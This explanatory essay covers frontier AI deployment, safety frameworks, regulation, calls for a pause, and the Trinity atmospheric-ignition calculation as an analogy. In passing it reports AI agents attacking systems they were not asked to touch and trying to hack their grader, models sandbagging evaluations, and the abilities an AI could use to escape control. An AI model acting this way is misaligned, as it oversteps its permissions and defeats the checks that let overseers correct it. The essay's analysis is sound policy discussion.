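# The danger of deploying powerful AI before its effects are understood, and the comparison with nuclear weapons

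## How AI systems are released and what is checked first

Deployment is the step at which an AI system goes into real use, by the public, by selected customers or inside the company that made it. Debate centres on frontier models, the general-purpose models at or near the highest level of ability at the time. A handful of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build these models, and people all over the world use them for news, advice and help with work. Critics say these companies put systems able to reshape society into wide use before anyone can predict their effects, and often compare this with the making of the atomic bomb. Defenders reply that releasing systems in stages is the best way for developers to find and manage harms. Others would restrict the strongest systems to selected users.

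### From training to release

A developer first pretrains the model, using software to adjust a very large set of numbers, called parameters or "weights", until the model predicts text well. Engineers then train it further, partly through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and receives a reward for success. Nobody programs the model's abilities line by line, so the developer has to test the model to find out what it can do, after training and increasingly during it.

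A company's staff often use a new model before anyone else does. They may use it to write code, run experiments or help build the next model. This internal deployment carries its own risks. In August 2026, OpenAI acknowledged in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as the models improve. After a security incident involving Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, the company had stopped running its frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then let the work resume piece by piece.

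Pre-deployment evaluation, the testing of a model's abilities and behaviour before release, overlaps with both training and internal use. The research group METR compared the safety policies of twelve companies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) and found that developers typically plan to test during training, before deployment and again afterwards.

Developers can release a model to different degrees. In a restricted release, the developer gives the model only to selected users, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 because of its hacking ability, or blocks the riskiest abilities for everyone. In a general release, anyone can sign up, but the model still runs on computers the developer controls, so the developer can watch for misuse, add safeguards or withdraw the model. The developer can no longer withdraw a model after publishing its weights,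 because anyone can keep a copy. People can also run such an open-weight model privately and retrain it to remove its safeguards. Models don't have to go through these stages in order, and many skip some. In 2019, OpenAI published the weights of GPT-2 one version at a time, starting with the smallest.

### What developers check, and who decides

Developers test for dangerous abilities by giving the model tasks that would help an attacker. For biological weapons, METR reports, this can mean writing questions with biologists and comparing the model's long answers with those of experts, or running an uplift trial, in which novices attempt a task with the model's help and researchers measure how much it helps. Testers have to bring out everything the model can do, because a careless prompt or a model that underperforms in tests ("sandbagging") would produce a falsely low score. Developers also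 use red-teamers, who try to provoke bad behaviour. They coax the model into answering requests it should refuse, or put it in situations where lying or getting out of its permitted workspace would be to its advantage. These tests cannot prove that a model is safe, since a clean result may only mean that the testers did not think of the right question.

What happens after a bad result depends on the company's own safety framework. The idea behind these frameworks is that a company would state that training a model with certain capabilities is unsafe unless certain protections are in place, and would then feel pressure to build them in time. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum by one of the people who developed the idea with METR in 2023, explains this reasoning. A capability threshold is the level of dangerous ability at which the protections become necessary.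 Of the twelve frameworks in METR's comparison, nine contain such thresholds, nine contain conditions for halting a deployment, and eight contain conditions for halting development. The dangers they most commonly cover are help with biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two capability levels, High and Critical, in each of three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. In biology, a model reaches High if it gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat. It reaches Critical if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can make a dangerous agent without human intervention when connected to laboratory equipment. OpenAI promises not to release a High model until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. A Critical model also requires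 safeguards during development, and OpenAI promises to halt further development until it has specified what safeguards would be adequate.

OpenAI decides internally whether to release a model. Its Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, reviews one report on the model's capabilities and another on its safeguards. The group then judges the remaining risk and, according to OpenAI, advises whether the model is safe enough to deploy. The company's leadership may approve or reject the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision.

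On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), that it could not rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, had reached the upper threshold, Critical cyber capability. In response to this finding and to the earlier Hugging Face incident, the company paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment and held back its largest planned training run. Because of the finding, it also imposed its strictest security on work with Astra. Some of Astra's training continued under those conditions, although a literal reading of the framework might suggest a full halt. The government had no formal role; a White House official told Axios, in *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), that the company had informed the administration voluntarily. The threshold did slow work on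 a product, and by OpenAI's account the tighter security was burdensome. But OpenAI also ran the tests, interpreted them and chose what slowing down would mean, and eleven days after the announcement it said that it would revise the framework.

Anthropic published the first framework of this kind in September 2023 and describes it as voluntary (Anthropic, 2026). The version in force since July, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), provides for published risk reports, a safety roadmap and external review. The research organisation GovAI assessed an earlier 2026 version in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. GovAI thought the reports and roadmap improved transparency, but noted that they still rely largely on the company's own reporting. It also worried that rivals would use the revision as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

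### Legal duties in California and the European Union

Until recently, a company's safety framework was only a promise. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* sets out its main duties. Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model, covering such things as the model's intended uses and any restrictions on its use. Large developers, which MultiState (2025) describes as those with revenue of $500 million or more, must also publish a safety framework and comply with it. Their transparency reports must summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk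 from internal use of their models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they set. The law therefore also covers models that have not been released to the public.

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident, according to the law firm Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets a much higher threshold for severe harm: thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. A model could therefore pose a catastrophic risk under the law without meeting OpenAI's own threshold. OpenAI addresses this difference with a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to meet its legal obligations in California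 and Europe and which may define catastrophic risk differently.

SB 53 is a disclosure law and, as Moses (2026) notes in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, California's law sets no substantive standard that a frontier model must meet before release. A developer that honestly publishes a worrying assessment can still release the model. New York and Illinois have also chosen transparency and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) present this approach as an answer to an "evidence dilemma" in which a government that acts early may entrench rules that do not work, while one that delays may leave society exposed to serious risks. They argue that compulsory disclosure gives legislators evidence for later rules, provided that public bodies can verify companies' disclosures.

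The European Union has taken stronger powers under its AI Act. Providers of the most advanced general-purpose models must notify the European Commission when they know they are developing one, and must assess and mitigate its "systemic risks". The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists among these risks chemical, biological and nuclear incidents, cyber offence, loss of control, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights. According to the Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand access to a model for evaluation, require a provider to reduce a risk, and have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's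 *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

It is hard to say yet how much these powers will matter. The Commission prefers to begin with what it calls technical compliance dialogues, and Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a finding that the office's planned staff and budget look inadequate for the work. Neither California nor the EU requires developers to get a licence before releasing a frontier model.

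### Three meanings of "not understood"

People on every side of the argument agree that AI is in some sense not understood, but this can mean at least three things. It can mean that nobody can explain how a model works inside. Engineers can read every one of its weights and still be unable to say why it gave a particular answer. It can also mean that nobody can foresee how the model will behave in use, when millions of people make requests that no tester imagined, or when it works for hours on its own with access to other computers. Or it can mean that nobody knows how widespread use will affect society, for example by changing where people get their news or how beginners learn a trade. These effects could be bad even if every answer were accurate and polite.

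People can know how a model behaves and affects society without knowing how it works internally. Doctors had seen what aspirin did for patients, and they prescribed it for some seventy years before pharmacologists explained how it works. A full account of a model's internal workings would help predict its behaviour, but the dispute over deployment is mostly about behaviour in use and effects on society.

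The usual checks cover these two unevenly. Evaluations and red-teaming sample a model's behaviour, chiefly for signs that it might lead to mass harm. They largely miss slow social effects. At OpenAI, this is because the company tracks a capability only if, among other conditions, tests can measure it and the harm would be severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI measures severity in deaths, grave injuries and economic damage, which would hardly capture a gradual decline in the reliability of what people read. The gap is only partial, since Google DeepMind has thresholds for harmful manipulation and the EU counts it as a systemic risk. Still, evaluators can test whether a model manipulates one person far more easily than they can measure the combined effect of a billion conversations.

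### Scale and pace

OpenAI launched ChatGPT, the chatbot that brought such models to a mass public, on 30 November 2022. By the end of August 2026, the company reported more than a billion weekly users (*A milestone in expanding access to AI*, 2026). The latest figure is about 1.2 billion, up from just over 900 million in February (Faisal, *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide*, 2026). These are OpenAI's own counts and are probably somewhat generous, since the company acknowledges that a person with several accounts or devices can be counted more than once (Radar Digital, *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users*, 2026). But several other AI services are also widely used, and there is little reason to doubt that more than a billion people now use AI.

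New models arrive every few weeks or months. When OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, it named six systems for which it had published safety findings, from GPT-4o in May 2024 to GPT-4.5 in February 2025, or about one release every eight weeks. OpenAI acknowledges in the framework that faster releases call for evaluations that can keep up, with deeper examinations only periodically. The pace has not obviously slowed since, even with a pause over GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI was still holding back much of the work on that model in mid-August 2026, but by 17 November, when the testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked the newest models, its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, was already in public use. Most studies of how a technology affects its users take longer than those three months to go from design to publication.

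## The case for waiting until the effects are understood

One response to the pace of new releases is to make them wait. Computer scientists, members of Congress and consumer groups have called for some form of waiting, and so, in a qualified way, has the head of Anthropic. They disagree about what should wait and for how long, but most of what they say fits into a single argument:

1. AI can reshape society.
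2. People and institutions already give it roles on which much depends, such as supplying news and advice, writing software and guarding computer networks.
3. Nobody can yet predict its effects in those roles, or the effects of the more capable systems that will follow.
4. Some of the possible harms would be irreversible, meaning that withdrawing or repairing the system would not undo them.
5. The people who would bear those harms have not agreed to run the risk.
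6. Wide deployment should therefore wait until there is evidence that it is safe.

The conclusion follows from the five premises only if one also assumes that waiting would produce the missing evidence and that the delay would do less harm than it might prevent. People who accept all five premises still disagree about these two assumptions.

### Who relies on which premise

Few people in the debate deny that AI could reshape society. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) that humanity was about to receive "almost unimaginable power", and he doubted whether its social and political systems were mature enough to handle it. There is also little doubt that AI already does important work. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei noted that within four years models had gone from barely writing a line of working code to writing most of the code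 at major AI companies. Critics of today's products focus much of their criticism on these existing uses. In September 2026 the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) joined Consumer Reports, Common Sense Media and others in telling Senate leaders in a letter that AI companies had repeatedly broken the public's trust by releasing products that endanger users.

Scientists tend to stress the failure of prediction. Osborne and Barez (2026), in *Flying blind into the AI age*, call for better tools to measure the safety of advanced systems. In *A Potential Path to Safer AI Development*, Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited researchers in the field, compares the present course of AI development to driving an unknown mountain road in fog so thick that the driver may be lucky but cannot see the next bend in time to slow down.

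For people who fear human extinction, irreversibility matters most. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) sets out the view of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has warned of this danger for many years. The institute expects human extinction if anyone builds superintelligence, AI far more capable than people in every field, with anything like today's understanding. On this view, it hardly matters how many people use chatbots for news. A dangerous enough model could do its damage from inside the developer's data centre before any customer had tried it, so a rule about wide deployment would come too late. People with this fear therefore usually ask for limits on training as well.

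Unlike the other premises, the need for consent would still matter if the risk were small and well understood. A researcher leaving Anthropic put the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years at more than 10 percent and accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives", according to Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'*. A more reassuring estimate would not fully answer that charge, because the companies would still be taking the risk on everyone else's behalf. Individual consent is also impossible, because a person who declines to use ChatGPT still lives among employers, voters and hackers who use it. Any consent would have to be collective, through a legislature or some other public body.

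### The Collingridge dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described a recurring problem. While a technology is new, people can change it easily, but they know too little about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are clear, so much else depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. One of his cases was lead in petrol. Refiners added it to stop engines from knocking, and carmakers then designed engines that needed it. Removing the lead later meant changing the engines and the refineries as well as the fuel.

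AI seems to be following the same path, and quickly. Companies have already built products on models they would struggle to replace. This is a reason to act early, while it is still easy to change course. Delay alone helps keep that option open, but it doesn't reveal a model's effects. If a company holds a model back for a year and nobody studies it, nobody will understand it any better at the end. Even with study, laboratory research may never show what happens when a billion people use the model.

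Collingridge advised decision-makers to prefer technologies whose mistakes show up early and are easy to fix, rather than wait for better forecasts, which he expected to keep failing. A chatbot that runs on its maker's own servers meets that standard fairly well, at least until schools and hospitals come to depend on it. An open-weight model with a dangerous ability meets it poorly, and a system that might kill everyone is the worst case. His advice therefore supports waiting mainly when a mistake could not be corrected, and otherwise supports making sure mistakes can still be corrected.

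### Technology as an experiment on society

The sociologists Wolfgang Krohn and Johannes Weyer reached a related conclusion in *Society as a Laboratory* (1994). Scientists cannot learn everything about a nuclear reactor or a genetically modified crop in a laboratory, so the research continues outside it during the first real uses, and the public become its subjects whether or not anyone admits that this is an experiment.

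If deployment is an experiment on people, the ethics of human experiments ought to apply. In *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology* (2016), the Dutch philosopher Ibo van de Poel adapted the principles of medical research into sixteen conditions. Experimenters should proceed only if they have no other reasonable way to get the knowledge. They should monitor and contain the risks, scale up deliberately, and be able and willing to stop. They should inform the people involved and let them withdraw. Because millions of people cannot each give individual consent, van de Poel also asks for approval by a democratically legitimate body. Experimenters should compensate for any harm they cannot reverse.

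Chatbots meet some of these conditions, since developers can monitor and withdraw the models they host. But public demand and competition, far more than any plan, determined how fast ChatGPT spread, and no legislature approved the experiment beforehand. Users can stop using the app, but no one can opt out of its effects on the supply of information. Publishing a powerful model's weights fits van de Poel's list even less well, because the developer can then no longer stop the experiment.

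Van de Poel proposed the framework because he thought deep social change could not be reliably predicted, and that societies would have to learn by careful trial. He did not intend it as an argument for inaction. The framework does, however, forbid the common shortcut of discovering through public use dangers that testers could have found before release.

### The 2023 letter and Amodei's reply

In March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter titled *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. More than 30,000 people eventually signed it, including Bengio, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and Elon Musk. They asked every laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. GPT-4 itself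 could stay in use. The signatories wanted developers to build powerful systems only when "confident that their effects will be positive and their risks will be manageable". During the pause, laboratories and outside experts were to write shared safety protocols to ensure that systems following them were safe beyond a reasonable doubt. The signatories also objected to leaving such decisions to unelected technology leaders, which is a form of the consent premise.

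No leading laboratory paused, no government stepped in, and Musk founded an AI company of his own that year.

Amodei still thinks the letter made little sense at the time. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he recalls asking what anyone would have done with the extra months. The models of 2023 could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone very effectively, so studying their dangers seemed to him like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. This is a fair objection to the assumption that waiting produces evidence, but a weaker one to the letter as a whole, because the signatories also wanted time to write protocols and set up regulators, and legislators had plenty of that work to do in 2023.

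By September 2026 Amodei had concluded that the time gained by slowing down would now be well spent, because current models can do dangerous things and researchers can learn a great deal from them about why. He gives two reasons for slowing down. The first is that AI systems have begun to do much of the work of building their successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement, which has made progress drastically faster since about the summer. The second is an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that were unrelated to their task and that nobody had asked them to attack, and tried to hack the program grading them. The damage was minimal, but Amodei worries that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm with equally bad aims could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

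Amodei proposes three steps. First, companies would give outside evaluators the same access as an employee, which Anthropic committed itself to doing at once. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. Amodei believes that even one or two extra years before models reach critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk. He also concedes that outside evaluators are necessary because, although Anthropic's risk reports run to hundreds of pages, "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*).

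Musk and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, both responded favourably to the essay, although Altman had answered earlier calls for slower development by defending the release of systems in steps. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees that a commercial race makes the risks worse, but points out that Amodei, who proposes to set its pace, runs the company that is winning it and is preparing to sell shares to the public. Karpf's criticism doesn't weaken Amodei's account of the danger, but it is a reason not to let companies decide by themselves when they have slowed down enough.

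### Irving's estimate of 50 percent

Geoffrey Irving thinks it is time for a pause. He is a former chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute and previously worked on AI at OpenAI and DeepMind. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, Irving (2026) puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50 percent, and expects the actions of the next two to ten years to determine whether it does.

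Irving does not offer the figure as a precise calculation. He thinks survival depends on what AI systems can do, what they are motivated to do and how people act, and experts still disagree about fundamental questions in all three areas. *TIME Essay Warns of 50% Chance Superintelligent AI Kills Humanity* (2026), a summary on the news site Newsroom America, reports that Irving believes an AI would need only four kinds of skill to kill everyone: hacking to take over computers and move between them, persuading people to act for it, concealing its thoughts, and planning and coordinating with other agents. He notes that companies deliberately train for abilities very close to these.

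The Hugging Face incident makes that part of the case more credible, since the agents combined hacking with coordination without being prompted to. It does not show that a future system would aim to kill anyone. TIME had earlier reported Irving's view that alignment, the task of getting AI to do what people want, is solvable, but that progress was slow and commercial pressure made it hard for companies to put safety first. His pessimism is largely about timing, so it makes sense for him to want a pause.

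Irving's "50 percent" seems to be only a way of expressing ignorance, and somebody equally ignorant could have picked 5. His conclusion would still hold at 5 percent, since few people would board an aircraft with that chance of crashing. His more important claim is that the disagreements will not end until it is too late to change course. This is an extreme form of Collingridge's dilemma, because control would become impossible after the evidence arrived, whereas Collingridge usually had in mind control that was slow and expensive.

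### What should wait, and until when

People who accept the argument ask for at least four different things, the mildest of which is a slower pace. Amodei favors this over a halt, and in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) he calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not develop powerful AI first and that the benefits are great. He also believes people can build AI safely, though he says Anthropic would stop if it came to think otherwise. As a first experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research to improve later models. The wait delays one internal use of the model and need not delay its release.

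The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström finds Amodei's offer absurdly small. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he describes a driver doing 90 kilometres an hour through fog somewhere near the Grand Canyon. He once thought Amodei was proposing to slow to 50, but now thinks the figure is closer to 85, when the driver ought to stop. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz makes a broader criticism in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), saying that Amodei asserts, without really arguing for it, that good management and moderate caution can make the risk very small. Amodei calls the waiting period a small first step, but two weeks is hard to reconcile with his belief that one or two years would make the difference.

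A stronger demand is that companies prove their systems are safe, or get a government's approval, before release. ARI and its fellow signatories want mandatory standards and independent examination of models before companies deploy them, internally as well as externally. Celeste Maloy, a Republican sponsor of the proposed SAFE AI Act, wants companies to "show they've done their homework before those systems go into wide use" (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

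Bills now before Congress would do this in different ways, though none is yet law. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to have an advanced model tested by independent organisations and then get approval before releasing it. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, call this a full licensing regime and think it would in effect write the Trump administration's current practice into law. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026), Schiff gives as one reason Congress's failure to regulate social media, which he takes as a warning against letting technology companies regulate themselves.

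The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside the companies to test models before any deployment, internal or external. Models would have to meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block one that seemed unacceptably dangerous. The two bills may differ when nobody can tell whether a model is safe. A developer without approval has to wait under MONITOR, while under SAFE the outcome would depend largely on how the government wrote its standards and whether the Secretary chose to act. But SAFE covers internal use, and Hashim and colleagues judge it the strongest bill. It would also let the government cap how fast a company's models gain ability, making Amodei's pacing an enforceable rule. Their main worry is that most of its measures, apart from emergency orders to halt, would take 18 months to begin. At the rate OpenAI was releasing models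 in 2024 and early 2025, it would release nine or ten more in that time.

A pause in development goes further, because it would stop work on new models even if the last one did well in its tests. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts the course of AI, would pause research and development as soon as possible. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), he argues that this would give the United States more time and show China that it was serious, and that the two could then negotiate a slowdown. If China refused, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without losing their lead. Lifland and Amodei differ chiefly over how long it will take to learn to make superintelligence safe. Amodei thinks a year or two could help greatly, but Lifland thinks that reducing the risk to a very small level would take many years, far longer than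 America's lead over China, so an international agreement is probably necessary.

The most sweeping demand is a ban. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and pause advanced development. A ban could also be temporary. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until it had strong public support and scientists broadly agreed that developers could build it safely. But lawmakers have to define what they are banning before it exists, and too broad a definition would include ordinary products. Reason, an American libertarian magazine, argued in November 2026 that the Sanders bill would criminalise AI already in use.

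### Must anyone be able to foresee the effects?

In 2023, Reason magazine made the more general objection that the pause letter, by requiring confidence that a technology's effects will be positive, demanded foresight that nobody has. No one could have given that assurance about the printing press or the web. Taken literally, the standard might never allow anything to be released. People discover many social effects only through use, so a ban on use would also prevent them from gathering the evidence needed to lift it.

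One reply is that a company releasing a model also relies on foresight, because it is betting that the harms will be small or repairable. Lack of knowledge therefore favours release no more than delay. *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, part of the online material for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, similarly argues that nobody knows when smarter-than-human AI will arrive, and probably nobody will until it is too late, so people who refuse to act under uncertainty will never act.

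A better reply is that the burden of proof should grow with the size and permanence of the possible harm. If a chatbot gives bad tax advice, its developer can correct it the following week, so modest evidence of safety is enough. A model that could help someone start a pandemic calls for strong evidence before release, and even stronger evidence before anyone publishes its weights. If a model might escape human control, the company needs the evidence before using it internally. Developers would have to give good grounds for thinking that a few specific disasters will not happen, but they would not have to foresee every effect of AI on society. This is difficult, but testers can at least work on it.

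Large stakes also justify effort from people who are unsure how worried to be, such as the mathematician Timothy Gowers. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026), he calculates that lowering the probability of extinction by 0.1 percent would save more than eight million lives in expectation. This supports research into safety, which costs little. It does not by itself justify a pause, because a pause would also delay benefits, and some of those losses would be permanent too. Amodei's father, for example, died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. Extinction, however, would prevent all later cures. Economists have formal ways of weighing the losses from delay against the value of keeping options open.

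The principle also requires somebody to show that the harm is plausible, or anyone who could imagine a catastrophe could stop anything. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei complained that some of the loudest voices of 2023 and 2024 had called for extreme action without the evidence to justify it. Lawfare quotes him as insisting that an honest search for evidence of danger must also be able to find a lack of it. Likewise, if developers must show that a model is safe, the test should be one that a model could pass, because an impossible test would amount to a ban.

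With those limits, the argument for waiting is strong for abilities that could kill large numbers of people and for systems that might escape control. It is much weaker for the everyday use of chatbots for news and advice. There, harm builds up gradually, developers can change a model after release, and close monitoring would usually teach people more than delay. There is no settled standard for how much evidence would be enough in the gravest cases. The physicist Max Tegmark has proposed that companies calculate the probability of losing control before they build superintelligence, as scientists calculated before the first atomic test whether the explosion could ignite the atmosphere.

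## What was calculated before the first atomic test, and the call to do the same for AI

The physicist Edward Teller prompted the calculation that Tegmark wants companies to copy. In the summer of 1942, J. Robert Oppenheimer gathered a small group in Berkeley, California, to work out whether anyone could build a fission bomb, which gets its energy by splitting heavy atoms such as uranium. Teller was already thinking about a fusion bomb, which would get its energy by joining light atoms, as the sun does. He hoped the heat of a fission bomb could set off a vessel of deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, and this led him to ask what the same heat would do to the air.

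Air is mostly nitrogen, and two nitrogen nuclei that collide hard enough can fuse and release energy. If that energy made more nitrogen fuse, the reaction might spread through the whole atmosphere and kill everyone. Oppenheimer was alarmed enough to take a train to see Arthur Compton, who ran the bomb project's laboratory in Chicago. *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024) reports that Compton later recalled they thought more experiments were necessary to rule the danger out. They pressed on because they feared that German physicists were building a bomb for Hitler (Nautilus). Meanwhile, Hans Bethe, the group's authority on fusion, found ignition "just incredibly unlikely", as he told the science journalist John Horgan in 1991. *Oppenheimer, Bethe and the Doomsday Hypothesis* (Horgan, 2023) reprints Bethe's account, in which he soon convinced both Teller and Oppenheimer.

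### Energy gained and energy lost

The fullest version of the argument is in LA-602, a secret report that Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller finished in August 1946, a year after the first atomic test. It may not follow the wartime reasoning exactly. The argument rests on the principle that a fire spreads only if it produces heat faster than it loses heat.

The three men began with the reaction they thought most dangerous, in which two nitrogen nuclei turn into a magnesium nucleus and a helium nucleus. They assumed every such reaction would release the most energy possible, 17.7 million electronvolts.

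They then had to estimate how often nitrogen nuclei would fuse. Nuclei are positively charged and repel one another, so most never get close enough to fuse. Nobody had measured the rate for nitrogen, so they based their estimate on the size of the nucleus and assumed that any two nuclei that touched would react. They calculated the rate twice, once ignoring the repulsion and once allowing for it using a theory by George Gamow.

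On the other side of the account was radiation. Fusion heats the nuclei, the nuclei pass some of their energy to electrons, and hot electrons give off X-rays as they swerve past nuclei. Air is transparent to these X-rays, so their energy escapes instead of heating the next layer of air. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller divided the rate of loss by the rate of production and called the result the safety factor:

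safety factor = energy lost per second ÷ energy produced per second

The reaction can sustain itself only if the factor falls below 1. The factor stayed above 1 at every temperature they considered, but it shrank as the air got hotter. Its lowest value was only about 1.6, according to the nuclear historian Alex Wellerstein, whose comments Horgan also reprints. Wellerstein thinks they found this uncomfortably low, given how much they did not know.

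However, the margin would become that thin only if the air reached many tens of billions of degrees Fahrenheit. In an article for the public, Bethe (1946) put the temperature of the air or water around an atomic bomb at roughly a million degrees, because the explosion also has to heat the bomb's casing and machinery. A much larger bomb would heat more air, but in a big enough volume of hot air, the X-rays would strike hot electrons on their way out and carry off still more energy.

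Bethe's second argument came from astronomy. The elements in air and water are common in stars, whose centres are at about 20 million degrees. If the nuclei of these elements reacted readily at such temperatures, the stars would have used them up or would produce far more energy. He gave this argument less weight because the temperatures inside stars are themselves derived from theory. He was confident that existing bombs were safe "by enormous margins", but he wanted physicists to do a detailed new analysis before anyone tested an improved design.

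The physicists had no measurements of how readily nitrogen fuses, so, as Wiescher and Langanke point out, they could not call ignition strictly impossible before the first test. Konopinski and his co-authors ended their report, LA-602, by calling further work "highly desirable". In 1951, before the first hydrogen bomb test, Teller asked a group under Gregory Breit to redo the analysis from first principles, and they reached much the same conclusion. Physicists at Oak Ridge measured the nitrogen reaction with a new accelerator and found that nitrogen fuses less readily than LA-602 had assumed. For security reasons, nobody told them directly why the data mattered.

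The Livermore weapons laboratory studied the question again in 1975. In *LLL Comments on the Ultimate Catastrophe*, a letter to the government, the laboratory's director, Batzel (1975), described a simulated 375-megaton explosion, more than seven times the size of the largest bomb ever tested. His staff deliberately made the nitrogen far more reactive than it is, but the reaction still died out after adding less than 2.5 percent to the bomb's energy. Batzel called ignition "completely impossible".

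### Where "three in a million" comes from

The best-known number in this story, about three in one million, comes from an interview rather than from any of these calculations. Compton told the novelist Pearl Buck that he would have stopped the project if the chance of vaporising the earth had been higher than that. Buck published the interview in *The American Weekly* in 1959, fourteen years after the test, and added that calculation put the chance slightly lower. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes the passage.

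Three in a million was therefore the limit at which Compton said he would have stopped, and no one may ever have calculated that figure as the actual risk. LA-602 compares rates of energy gain and loss but gives no probability. Bethe told Horgan that Compton had seen neither Bethe's calculations nor Konopinski's better ones.

In 1975 Horace Dudley, a professor of radiation physics, revived the figure in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* as if it were an established estimate. Bethe answered in the same journal that no such probability had ever existed. He wrote, "Ignition is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible."

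Bethe was right that the air cannot burn in this way, however many bombs explode in it. But a probability can also describe how sure people are, and they had less reason to be sure in July 1945 than they had by 1975. Wellerstein suspects that Bethe had grown tired of the subject and played down how much concern there had been. Three months after the test, Teller wrote to the physicist Enrico Fermi that it had carried more risk than a hydrogen bomb would, because the physicists had needed to extrapolate further from known facts. On the morning of the test, Fermi had jokingly offered bets on whether the atmosphere would ignite, but when the flash came, James Conant, one of the project's senior administrators, thought for an instant that it had.

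Buck reported Compton's figure as three in one million, or about one in 333,000, but recent accounts often get it wrong. The Guardian's *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence* (2025) gave it as slightly less than one in three million, about a ninth of Buck's figure, and PC Gamer's *AI experts are calling for safety calculations akin to Compton's A-bomb tests* repeated this. Horgan made the same mistake in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* and in his 2023 version of that column. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025), which Tegmark wrote with his students, Engels, Baek and colleagues, calls the story apocryphal and puts the figure at three in 100,000, ten times what Buck reported and about ninety times what the Guardian did.

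### Castle Bravo and mistakes in the model

On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands. Its designers had predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons, but the actual yield was 15. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the fishermen died.

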